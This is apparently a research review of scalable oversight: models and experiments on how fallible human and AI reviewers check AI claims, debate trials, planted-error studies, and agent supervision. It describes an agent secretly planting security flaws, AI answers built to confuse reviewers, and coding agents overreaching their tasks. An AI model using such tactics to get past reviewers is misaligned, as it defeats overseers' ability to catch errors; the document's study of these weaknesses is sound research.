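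Suppose ten overseers score actions from 0 to 1, and κ is 3. If each score can be off by up to 0.1, then σ is 1 and harmful actions still get a penalty of at least 1, though λ may have to be three times as high as with perfect scores. If each score can be off by up to 0.15, the guaranteed penalty falls to zero and the result no longer applies.

This assumption limits the size of the overseer's error for every action in every situation. An overseer who is slightly off every time can satisfy it, but one who is exactly right 99 per cent of the time and completely fooled otherwise does not. Irving's ε allows the second overseer because it limits only the share of errors. The limit on size is far more demanding because it holds everywhere, so there is no μ to choose and an agent can't get round it by steering towards unusual cases. A single counterexample refutes it, such as a malicious program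 that an overseer rates as excellent, just as one slower response would refute the assumption that a driver always responds within 6 seconds.

The paper's main guarantee doesn't depend on this limit. The system raises λ after each harmful action and lowers it after each safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. In a test on 300 software problems, the agent received secret instructions to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. With a target of 5 per cent, the system accepted a flawed solution 5.0 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent without oversight. The share of problems solved fell from 29.0 to 14.3 per cent.

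To make these adjustments, the system has to receive feedback after each choice on whether the action was harmful. The researchers could provide this feedback in the test because they had planted the flaws themselves. Outside a test, someone would have to find the flaws, which again raises Wei Dai's question about where the right answers come from.

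## Step-by-step review of an AI's claim: the reviewer as a fallible checker

In a debate, a second AI looks for the mistake, but people who use a chatbot at work usually have to question the AI themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc model this situation in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026. Their reviewer can't see inside the AI and couldn't have produced its argument, but can ask for details and check them one at a time. Zhang and Sedoc (2025), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, had already called such a person an "Effective Verifier". In the 2026 model, this person can make mistakes while checking.

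The running example is a conference schedule that an AI proposes and claims has no conflicts. This means that every speaker and room is available when needed, and none is booked for two sessions at once. The organiser sees that Lee is both a keynote speaker and a panelist, and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. The AI has to cite both schedule entries. If they show that the keynote lasts until 10:30 and the panel starts at 10:15, the organiser has found a conflict without reading the rest of the schedule.

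The organiser rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it only once the passed checks provide enough evidence. A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim had a known chance of failing it. That chance is unknown if the organiser asks about Lee on a hunch, so the organiser lists all the requirements before the conversation starts and draws one at random for each check. The organiser also rejects the claim if the checks run out before there is enough evidence, so a rejection doesn't show that the schedule has a conflict.

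### How a false claim passes a check

Two numbers describe a check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the reviewer runs the check correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the reviewer runs the check correctly.

Suppose there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. A random draw picks the broken one 1 time in 50, so q is 0.98. If the organiser compares the times correctly in 9 checks out of 10, c is 0.9.

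To catch the false claim, the organiser must run the check correctly, which has probability at least c, and the correctly run check must expose the error, which has probability at least 1 − q. The claim therefore fails with probability at least c(1 − q), and it passes with probability at most

$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q)$

Here the bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.982. It counts every botched check as a pass, so it excludes any benefit from mistakes that happen to give the right result. If botched checks do always pass, the bound can be exact, so improving it would require knowing more about the reviewer's mistakes.

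### The evidence rule and its two guarantees

The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/\bar{q}$, and a failed check ends the review. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5 per cent, the score must reach 20.

With a stronger kind of check, where q = 0.5, a perfect reviewer doubles the score with every pass and reaches 32 after five. A reviewer with c = 0.9 multiplies the score by about 1.82 per pass, reaches 19.9 after five, and needs a sixth pass.

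The first guarantee is that the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however cleverly the AI adapts its answers. The proof treats the score as the money in a bet that can't be profitable on average:

1. Suppose the claim is false and the score is M. After the next check it is $M/\bar{q}$ with probability at most $\bar{q}$, and otherwise zero.
2. The average score after the check is therefore at most $\bar{q} \times M/\bar{q} = M$.
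3. Since the score starts at 1, its average stays at or below 1, even if the reviewer stops as soon as it reaches 20.
4. If more than 1 review in 20 reached a score of 20, those reviews alone would push the average above 1.

When every check has the same $\bar{q}$, a false claim survives $n$ checks with probability at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$. The longer argument also covers a reviewer who chooses different kinds of check as the conversation develops.

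The second guarantee concerns true claims, and it needs a third number, a, the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer, such as citing the right records. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold within the budget, the reviewer accepts a true claim with probability at least

$a_1 c_1 \times a_2 c_2 \times \dots \times a_K c_K$

In each round, the answer and the check are both correct with probability at least ac, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the bounds multiply even if the rounds are not independent. The first guarantee doesn't involve a, so it also holds for a dishonest AI.

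The two guarantees assume opposite worst cases for the same mistakes. The first assumes that a botched check always passes a false claim, and the second assumes that it always fails a true one. A tired organiser who approves everything would come close to the first worst case but would never reject a sound schedule.

Neither guarantee gives the probability that an accepted claim is true. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 schedules, of which 900 have conflicts. If the organiser accepts 5 per cent of those 900 and 80 per cent of the 100 sound ones, 45 of the 125 accepted schedules have conflicts.

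The limit also applies to only one review of one fixed claim. In practice, people ask the AI to correct a rejected answer, and checking the corrected answer starts a new review. If an AI submits 20 faulty schedules in a row and each has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 64 per cent. An organiser could divide the 5 per cent among the 20 attempts, but the score in each review would then have to reach 400, which takes about twice as many checks.

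### 149 checks for 50 requirements

If the organiser never makes a mistake, a schedule with one conflict among 50 requirements passes each random check with probability 0.98. The number of checks, n, must satisfy

$0.98^n \leq 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \geq \dfrac{\ln 20}{-\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$

The organiser therefore needs 149 checks, almost three times the length of the list.

An organiser with enough time should check all 50 requirements once, which is certain to find the conflict if the checking is perfect. If each check catches a conflict with probability c = 0.9, going through the list twice takes 100 checks and misses a conflict at most 1 per cent of the time, while random draws would take 165 checks to reduce the chance of a miss to 5 per cent. Random checking makes more sense when a false claim must break many requirements at once. If every faulty schedule broke at least 5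 of the 50, 29 random draws with perfect checking would be enough to reach the same 5 per cent.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser reviewing a schedule with 100 requirements has time for 20 random checks but needs 332 when c = 0.9. Follow-up questions add to the problem because the AI's answers can steer them and nobody knows how likely they are to expose a conflict. The organiser may still ask them if each round has a fixed chance of being a random check instead. If that chance is one in five, the review takes 1,663 rounds.

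So many checks also make it hard to accept a sound schedule. With 50 requirements, c = 0.99 and an AI that always answers adequately, the organiser needs 150 checks. The guaranteed chance of completing them all without a mistake is $0.99^{150} \approx 0.22$. Raising it to 0.80 would require an error rate of at most about one in 670 checks.

To reject fewer sound schedules, the organiser can repeat a failed check and reject the schedule only if the check fails again. This takes 152 draws instead of 150 and raises the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule to about 98 per cent. It works only if c also holds for the second check, so repeating the check doesn't help an organiser who misreads the same entry in the same way both times.

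### Why longer reviews fail

Stronger checks make the trade-off easier to see. In another of the paper's examples, q is 0.2, so a correctly run check exposes at least 80 per cent of false claims. The reviewer's c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 with each check, and the AI always answers adequately. The targets are at most 10 per cent false acceptance and at most 20 per cent false rejection, with time for 14 checks:

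| Checks, fixed in advance | False acceptance at most | False rejection at most | Both targets met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% | Yes |
| 11 | Under 0.001% | 19.9% | Yes |
| 12 | Under 0.001% | 22.0% | No |

Reviews of 2 to 11 checks meet both targets. A twelfth check gives the reviewer one more chance to fail a true claim by mistake, and one failure is enough to reject it. The slight decline in c also lowers the limit, since even 14 checks would meet both targets without it.

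Nobody would want 11 checks in this example, because the paper's main rule stops the review as soon as the score reaches the threshold, after two passes. The upper limit matters when each check is weak and the review has to be long. With this reviewer, if q were above about 0.8, the shortest review that controlled false acceptance would be longer than the longest one that controlled false rejection, so no length would control both. Each check must therefore expose at least roughly a fifth of false claims, but a random check of the 50-requirement schedule might expose only a fiftieth.

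### One full check or five small ones

A reviewer could also check the whole claim at once. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches using an AI's claim that multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), A and B, gives C.

In the full check, the reviewer multiplies A by B, which exposes every error if the reviewer does it correctly, so q is 0. The smaller check, which Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, uses a random column r of zeros and ones. The reviewer calculates A(Br) and Cr and sees whether they match, which takes far less arithmetic than the full check. If one entry of C is wrong, the results differ whenever r has a 1 in the position for that entry's column, which happens half the time. If several entries are wrong, the results still differ at least half the time, so q is 0.5.

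Both reviews get 120 units of effort, which the second divides equally among five checks. The targets are 5 per cent false acceptance and 10 per cent false rejection:

| Review | c for each check | False acceptance at most | False rejection at most | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full check | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.062 | No |
| Five small checks | About 0.99 | 0.033 | 0.089 | Yes |

The full check is the better test when carried out correctly, but its bound is worse because the reviewer is more likely to make mistakes with it. "Not certified" means only that these bounds don't prove that the review meets its targets, so the full check might still do better in practice.

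The result depends on how mentally demanding each check is, and Zhang and colleagues assumed those values. They gave the full check a cognitive load of 0.20. If the load were 0.10 and nothing else changed, the check's false-acceptance bound would fall to 0.034 and the check would meet both targets. By their formula, the full check meets both targets only if its load is below about 0.157, and nobody has measured whether the true load is above or below that.

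Some older evidence suggests that breaking up an argument helps people evaluate it. Ought (2020), a research organisation, had people evaluate arguments one step at a time. A baseline without any breakdown did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, while evaluations that broke the argument down one or two levels did better across a range of settings. This supports decomposition, but not the particular loads in the matrix example. That example also doesn't show any benefit from conversation, since a reviewer can run all five small checks on the submitted matrix without asking the AI anything.

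### Effort, load and expertise

The formula behind these numbers is

$c = f(e, \xi)\; e^{-\lambda / r(\xi)}$

In the first factor, e is the effort spent on the check and ξ is the reviewer's expertise, including access to tools. More of either raises f or leaves it unchanged. (The e in the second factor is the usual mathematical constant.) The load, λ, covers what the reviewer has to understand, remember and put together, and a higher load lowers c. Because of the term r(ξ), the same load lowers c less for an expert.

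Zhang and colleagues call the shape of this formula a modelling choice and its values illustrative. In their example with ξ = 10, f starts at 0.935 with no effort and reaches a ceiling of 0.995 at about 23 units of effort. The matrix figures follow from the same settings. Each small check gets 24 units, just enough to reach the ceiling, so the full check's 120 units don't raise f any further. Dividing the effort, which ought to be the main drawback of decomposition, therefore doesn't lower f.

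It is also odd that someone who makes no effort would run a check correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured a comparable curve for an AI reviewer looking for planted errors in figures taken from company statements. The reviewer caught none of the faulty drafts when it could look up no items, 32 per cent with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and 100 per cent with nine. These rates combine c with the chance that a lookup covers the right line, and they come from a language model, but they start at zero, as one would expect.

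Effort has diminishing returns, a simpler conclusion that depends less on the shape of f. With the illustrative values, the longest review that meets the earlier targets of 10 and 20 per cent has 4 checks for a budget of 20 units, 6 for 60 units and 10 for 180. Making the checks easier, for example by displaying the two schedule entries side by side, may help more than giving the reviewer extra time.

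People may be far less reliable than in these examples. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If a careful reading would have revealed every error, c was between 0.25 and 0.33, and the false-acceptance bound after a single reading would be about 0.7.

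The reviewer's reliability may also fall by more than 0.001 per check. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors disproportionately miss rare faults, so checking can take more effort as an AI gets more accurate. A long run of passes could also make a reviewer more likely to miss a fault within one review. However, the English breast-screening experts kept finding rare cancers at a steady rate, so a steep decline is not inevitable.

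### Answers designed to mislead

The hardest condition to satisfy is that c must hold at every point in every possible conversation, even after the worst answer the AI could give. Irving's ε, by contrast, limits the judge's share of errors over a distribution of questions.

Suppose an organiser runs 98 per cent of checks correctly when the AI's answers are clear and 70 per cent when they are confusing. If 1 answer in 100 is confusing, the average measured in ordinary use would be 97.7 per cent. But an AI defending a false claim could make every answer confusing, which would lower c to 0.7. With q = 0.5 and five checks, an organiser who assumed c = 0.98 would expect a false-acceptance bound of 0.035, when the correct bound is 0.116.

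The AI could make the check harder without saying anything untrue. It could cite the right two entries for Lee but give one in London time and the other in New York time, or surround them with pages of accurate but irrelevant records. Zhang and colleagues explicitly include such accurate but hard-to-check answers. They also say that a success rate averaged over participants, rounds or tasks is not evidence for the bound.

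An AI could also mislead unintentionally, and training that rewards answers that look right is only one reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that AI systems work so differently from people that their mistakes may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may have trouble spotting them. A value of c measured on human colleagues' mistakes could therefore be too high even for an honest AI.

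Designers can limit the answers the AI may give. The protocol already rejects a claim if the AI sends a badly formed or overlong message. For the schedule, designers could let the AI return only two record numbers, while ordinary software displays the matching entries in the same format. That removes most opportunities to confuse the organiser, and it makes c easier to test because there are fewer kinds of answer to try. Confirming that c is close to 1 still takes many trials.

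But the same software could probably compare the times as well, so the organiser would hardly be needed. The human reviewer matters most for arguments that don't fit a strict format, where the AI has the most freedom to mislead. The theorems also exclude contested judgements, claims whose evidence is unavailable, and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. These exclusions cover much of what people would like to know about software written by AI.

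### Simulations with two language models

The paper's simulations, most of which come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), use a language model as the reviewer. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the claim that looks weakest. The exchange lasts up to 12 turns.

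The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. The table counts an answer as accepted only if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it:

| Prover and verifier | Test | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
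| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, the first two verifiers rarely accepted wrong answers, but they rejected a third to nearly half of the right ones. On the harder test, Haiku accepted a slightly higher share of wrong answers than of right ones, and only 24 of the 158 answers it accepted were correct. It may have lacked the knowledge to check the answers. In the model, c may have been too low or q too high, but we can't tell which from the results.

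In two further tests, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong option on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. In the first, Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6.1 per cent). In the second, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence should be convincing, and Haiku accepted 18 (9.1 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. These low rates are less impressive than they look, because Haiku also rejected a third of the right answers when the prover was honest. The first guarantee also requires covering every possible strategy, and these tests covered only two styles of deception from one model.

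Even a perfect score in these tests would not have confirmed the theorems, because the verifier chose its own questions instead of running checks with a known q, and it kept no evidence score. Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees don't carry over to language models in these roles. The simulations provide even less evidence about c for people, since a language model doesn't get tired or bored near the end of a review and has no responsibility for the outcome. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people can perform the proposed checks reliably.

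## Experiments with human judges: can the assumptions be measured?

The lowest chance that the reviewer runs a check correctly, c, is still only an assumption. Researchers have, however, asked hundreds of people to judge AI systems' answers to questions whose right answers were known. But Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call the properties of the human judgements used to train and oversee AI "strikingly under-examined".

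### Checking an AI that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right about 75 per cent of them. Participants knew only that it was usually right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They could question GPT-3.5 freely and spent about seven minutes per question. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Participants got 71 per cent right, less than they would have scored by accepting every answer the AI gave. Those who read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped in the cases where the AI was wrong.

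For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. This group got 73 per cent right and the control group 74 per cent. Given the spread of the scores, a benefit of more than 1 percentage point is unlikely. The participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total and still scored slightly below the AI.

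Their confidence in the AI's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many took finding no contrary evidence as support for the answer. "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided," one wrote. The second wave of participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but the effect remained. The research questions were also poor, since experts thought only 39 per cent of them were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

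Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored 88 and 90 per cent, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while another two scored 50 and 58 per cent. With scores this spread out, the average is a poor guide to how well a particular reviewer will do.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong number for a judge model. With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time,

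$\text{accuracy} = 0.75 \times (1 - \text{false rejection}) + 0.25 \times (1 - \text{false acceptance})$

A judge who accepts everything scores 75 per cent but has a false-acceptance rate of 100 per cent. A score of 74 per cent could come from a judge who accepts nearly everything, or from one who accepts 60 per cent of the wrong answers and rejects 15 per cent of the right ones.

The extended version of the paper by Recchia and colleagues lets readers separate the two errors in the first study. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 120 of them, or about 62 per cent, did not end up with the right answer. The other 72 did, but that number overstates the participants' own success, because in 20 of those cases the AI itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The overall accuracy implies that participants rejected about 18 per cent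 of the AI's right answers.

### A simpler explanation for an earlier success

These results contrast with an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to an AI did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. One possible reason is that the people had learned to cross-examine the AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. Participants who answered correctly had taken 4.5 turns on average, and those who answered incorrectly had taken 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants had not consulted the AI.

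Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. If a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of the questions and the AI is right about 70 per cent of the others, the pair scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79 per cent, even though the person never found a flaw in anything the AI wrote. This strategy stops helping once the AI knows everything the person knows.

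The transcripts don't prove this explanation, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The explanation also fails for the other half of the experiment, in which people answered questions about a long story with too little time to read it. The teams did better there too, but accuracy was unrelated to the length of the conversation.

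### Debate in front of human judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. According to the history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text. Debate later beat *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not see. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes human trials from 2020 in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. The agenda lists a human trial of prover-estimator debate as future work.

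Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat because experimenters usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues point out that real AI systems choose their own answers and are usually right. They knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten advice from a frontier model that chose its own answer.

The newest human results come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, with 507 participants. The debates concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after reading:

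| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The gains in the first and third rows are statistically significant. The paper cites the gain in the last row as evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions, but a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 1.0).

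Debate clearly moved judges towards the true statement, but about 42 per cent still chose the false one. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would put the true success rate between about 47 and 68 per cent. Unlike the consultancy group, the debate group started below 50 per cent, so its lower starting point may explain part of the difference between their gains.

Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often, which suggests accepting only confident verdicts. But in the study by Recchia and colleagues, people also became more confident in wrong answers, so the confidence cut-off would need to be tested with each method.

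### 199 checks without a mistake

None of these success rates is anywhere near the values in the proofs. In one example from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, c starts at 0.985. To support a claim that c is at least 0.985, an experimenter could give reviewers n checks and see whether they carry out every one correctly. If c were any lower than that, the chance of a perfect result would be below $0.985^n$. For 95 per cent confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

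$n \geq \dfrac{\ln 20}{-\ln 0.985} \approx 198.2$

So it takes 199 checks without a single mistake. The number rises quickly with the reliability required:

| Claimed value of c | Checks needed, with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.985 | 199 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

Good reviewers will often fail such a test. Someone who is right 99 per cent of the time meets the claimed accuracy of 0.985, but has only a 14 per cent chance of getting through 199 checks without a mistake. If the test allows one mistake, it needs 315 checks.

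An experiment of this size is feasible. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a trial in which people reviewed court cases with or without an AI assistant. Each person had 12 cases and up to 10 minutes for each, and the trial produced 204 evaluations per group. However, if time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a slow reviewer would look like one who accepts too much.

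The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but the 204 evaluations came from 17 people, and some people are consistently more careful than others. If the correlation between results from the same person is 0.1, the 204 evaluations carry about as much information as 97 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a c of only about 0.97.

It also assumes that the checks in the experiment are typical of those the reviewer will face later. Suppose reviewers always miss one kind of error, which occurs in 1 check in 1,000. A sample of 199 checks has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such error. The reviewers could pass the test, and then none of them would catch an AI that made this error every time.

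### Errors that gather where reviewers are weakest

An AI can find such a weakness without being malicious. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argued in May 2026 that training on human approval can leave mostly the errors that people miss. As an invented example, suppose an AI's work contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 95 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, or about 58 per cent overall. If training eliminates exactly the errors they caught, 5 obvious and 80 subtle ones are left. At the same rates, the reviewers would catch only 24 per cent of these.

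The AI now makes fewer than half as many errors. But an experimenter who measured the reviewers before the training would estimate that they catch more than twice as many of the remaining errors as they actually do.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that copies of an AI share weights and training data, and that human reviewers share biases. These similarities make checks less independent. If one reviewer misses an error, a second may well miss it too, and another copy of the AI may repeat it elsewhere.

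Face recognition provides some evidence from a much simpler task. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches proposed by commercial algorithms. Even untrained reviewers caught many false matches, but how many they caught varied significantly between algorithms that were about equally accurate. Stricter security settings also unintentionally increased risk where the system relied on human review, probably because a strict algorithm falsely matches only people who look very alike, and reviewers also find those matches hardest. Reviewers' error rate measured with one algorithm or setting may therefore be wrong for another.

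An AI that argues for its answers can persuade people to accept errors as well as select them. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers, so they became less accurate overall when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a fact-checking study in which AI explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. A value of c measured using answers without arguments would be too high for either situation.

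### Planting errors

In ordinary work, serious errors may be too rare to study. If 1 item in 200 is flawed, an experimenter would need about 40,000 items to see how people handle 199 flawed ones. Planting errors takes much less work, and it also lets the experimenter know the right answer.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for measuring these assumptions. The experimenter establishes the correct answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known error into another copy. Reviewers then receive either a neutral request or an explicit instruction to look for mistakes. Comparing the two conditions matters because people who know they are being audited may be more careful than they would be at work.

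A judge can also reject a flawed claim for a bad reason. One who rejects 60 per cent of claims at random will catch about 60 per cent of the planted errors without understanding any of them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides five collections of solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which experts have marked or described the errors. One part contains arguments that correctly call a program wrong but misidentify the bug. The researchers tested mainly AI models on these collections, but used a clinician's performance as the baseline for the medical questions in one of them.

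The proportion of planted errors affects the result. AISI warns that a person auditing an AI may see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. An experiment in which a quarter of the items are flawed would miss this problem. An experimenter could instead plant a few errors in the reviewers' normal work, but would then need much longer to collect 199 of them.

Experiments with planted errors also test only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. They can show that reviewers miss one of those kinds, but not that reviewers would catch any others. Having an AI search for errors that people miss reduces this gap, but only as far as the AI can search.

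### Ability and leniency

As the breast-screening study suggested, reviewers can become more reluctant to raise an alarm without any change in their ability to spot flaws. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study people watching for faint signals, separates reluctance from ability. It assumes that each item looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects everything above some threshold of suspicion. Flawed items look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some sound ones.

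Let H be the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects and F the share of sound ones. The reviewer's ability to tell them apart is

$d' = z(H) - z(F)$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A value of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell flawed items from sound ones.

For example, a reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of flawed items and 20 per cent of sound ones in the morning has a d′ of 1.68. If those rates fall to 60 and 8 per cent in the evening, d′ is 1.66. The reviewer's ability to tell flawed items from sound ones has hardly changed, but the threshold for rejecting an item has risen, so false acceptance has gone from 20 to 40 per cent. Better tools would not address the cause, but reminding the reviewer of the consequences of missing an error might.

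For the participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the rough figures of 38 and 18 per cent give a d′ of about 0.6. They were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they were also inclined to accept answers. With the same ability and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 62 per cent of the wrong answers but also rejected 38 per cent of the right ones.

Adding d′ to a judge model would let a proof cover a range of thresholds. The model would still be vulnerable to an adversary, because d′ depends on the items being reviewed as well as the reviewer, and an AI that learns to make flawed work look ordinary lowers it.

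### Experts who can only rule answers out

All these measurements need items with known answers. For the hardest questions, there may be no expert who knows the answer, but several who can rule out some of the possibilities. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgements.

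Each question has K possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each one. For every question, the experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's answer is the right one. Suppose the specialist says no. An AI that is right will never have chosen the excluded answer, while an AI that is wrong will have chosen it 1 time in K − 1. If the AI avoids the excluded answer in a share q of these cases, the estimate of its accuracy is

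$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$

With four possible answers and q = 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The experimenter doesn't need to know which of the AI's answers were right. The same formula would work for a human judge who picks one of the K answers after a debate, so it partly answers Wei Dai's question about how to measure a judge's errors without an answer key.

Exclusions require a larger sample than ordinary labels. With four possible answers and an accuracy of 0.7, matching the precision of 100 ordinary labels takes about 386 exclusions. With 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 0.2, it takes 7,100. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, exclusions alone gave an estimated accuracy of 11 per cent with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the estimate was close to useless. Yin and colleagues got much steadier results by combining exclusions with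 some ordinary labels.

The specialists' own mistakes are a bigger worry. If they exclude the right answer 2 per cent of the time, a perfect AI will have a q of 0.98. The formula then gives an accuracy of 0.94 with four answers and only 0.70 with sixteen. Yin and colleagues could not observe such mistakes because they generated the exclusions from known answers instead of asking specialists. Their method also gives only an average, so it can't show whether the errors would be worse when an AI chooses the questions.

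### Damage prevented

A supervisor who recognises that something is wrong may still fail to fix it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures this with AI agents that run the back office of a simulated online shop. The supervisors are also AI models, so the results don't describe people, but the scoring method could be used with human supervisors too.

The supervisor watches a recorded run and sees every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happens. It may replace one action in the whole run. The program then restores the shop to that moment, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also lets the agent continue five times from its own original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention, and each intervention costs 5 points for the interruption. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for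 failure and 25 for success:

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in successful runs | Gain on failing runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points | 19.7 |
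| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points | 18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol detected failures well, intervening in every failing run and in few of the others, but its interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 points. It often stepped in early and made the agent read a document, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. When Canale and Soulis showed it the same runs afterwards and told it that they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points.

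The mix of runs is unrealistic because 71 per cent of them were going to fail. If only 5 per cent were going to fail, Gemini's net score would fall to about 2.4 and Luna's to 0.6, because most interventions would be false alarms. The agents also made honest mistakes and did not try to hide anything.

Repeating the experiment with human supervisors would be practical. The AI supervisors each made between 746 and 964 decisions, so a person taking a minute per decision would need 12 to 16 hours. The experiment would measure how much harm an intervention prevents and how much loss it causes, two numbers that a supervisor model could use and that laboratory studies of judges lack.

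### What people approve for coding agents

Coding agents already ask their users for permission before many actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) works as a planted-error test of these requests. Participants faced the same seven actions in which an agent went beyond its task. One group decided on all of the agent's actions, a second used an automatic mode that still asked about the seven, and a third wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do:

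| Arrangement | Approved when asked | Carried out in total |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on every action | 96 of 238 (40%) | 40% |
| Automatic mode | 142 of 308 (46%) | 46% |
| Rules written in advance | 133 of 199 (67%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

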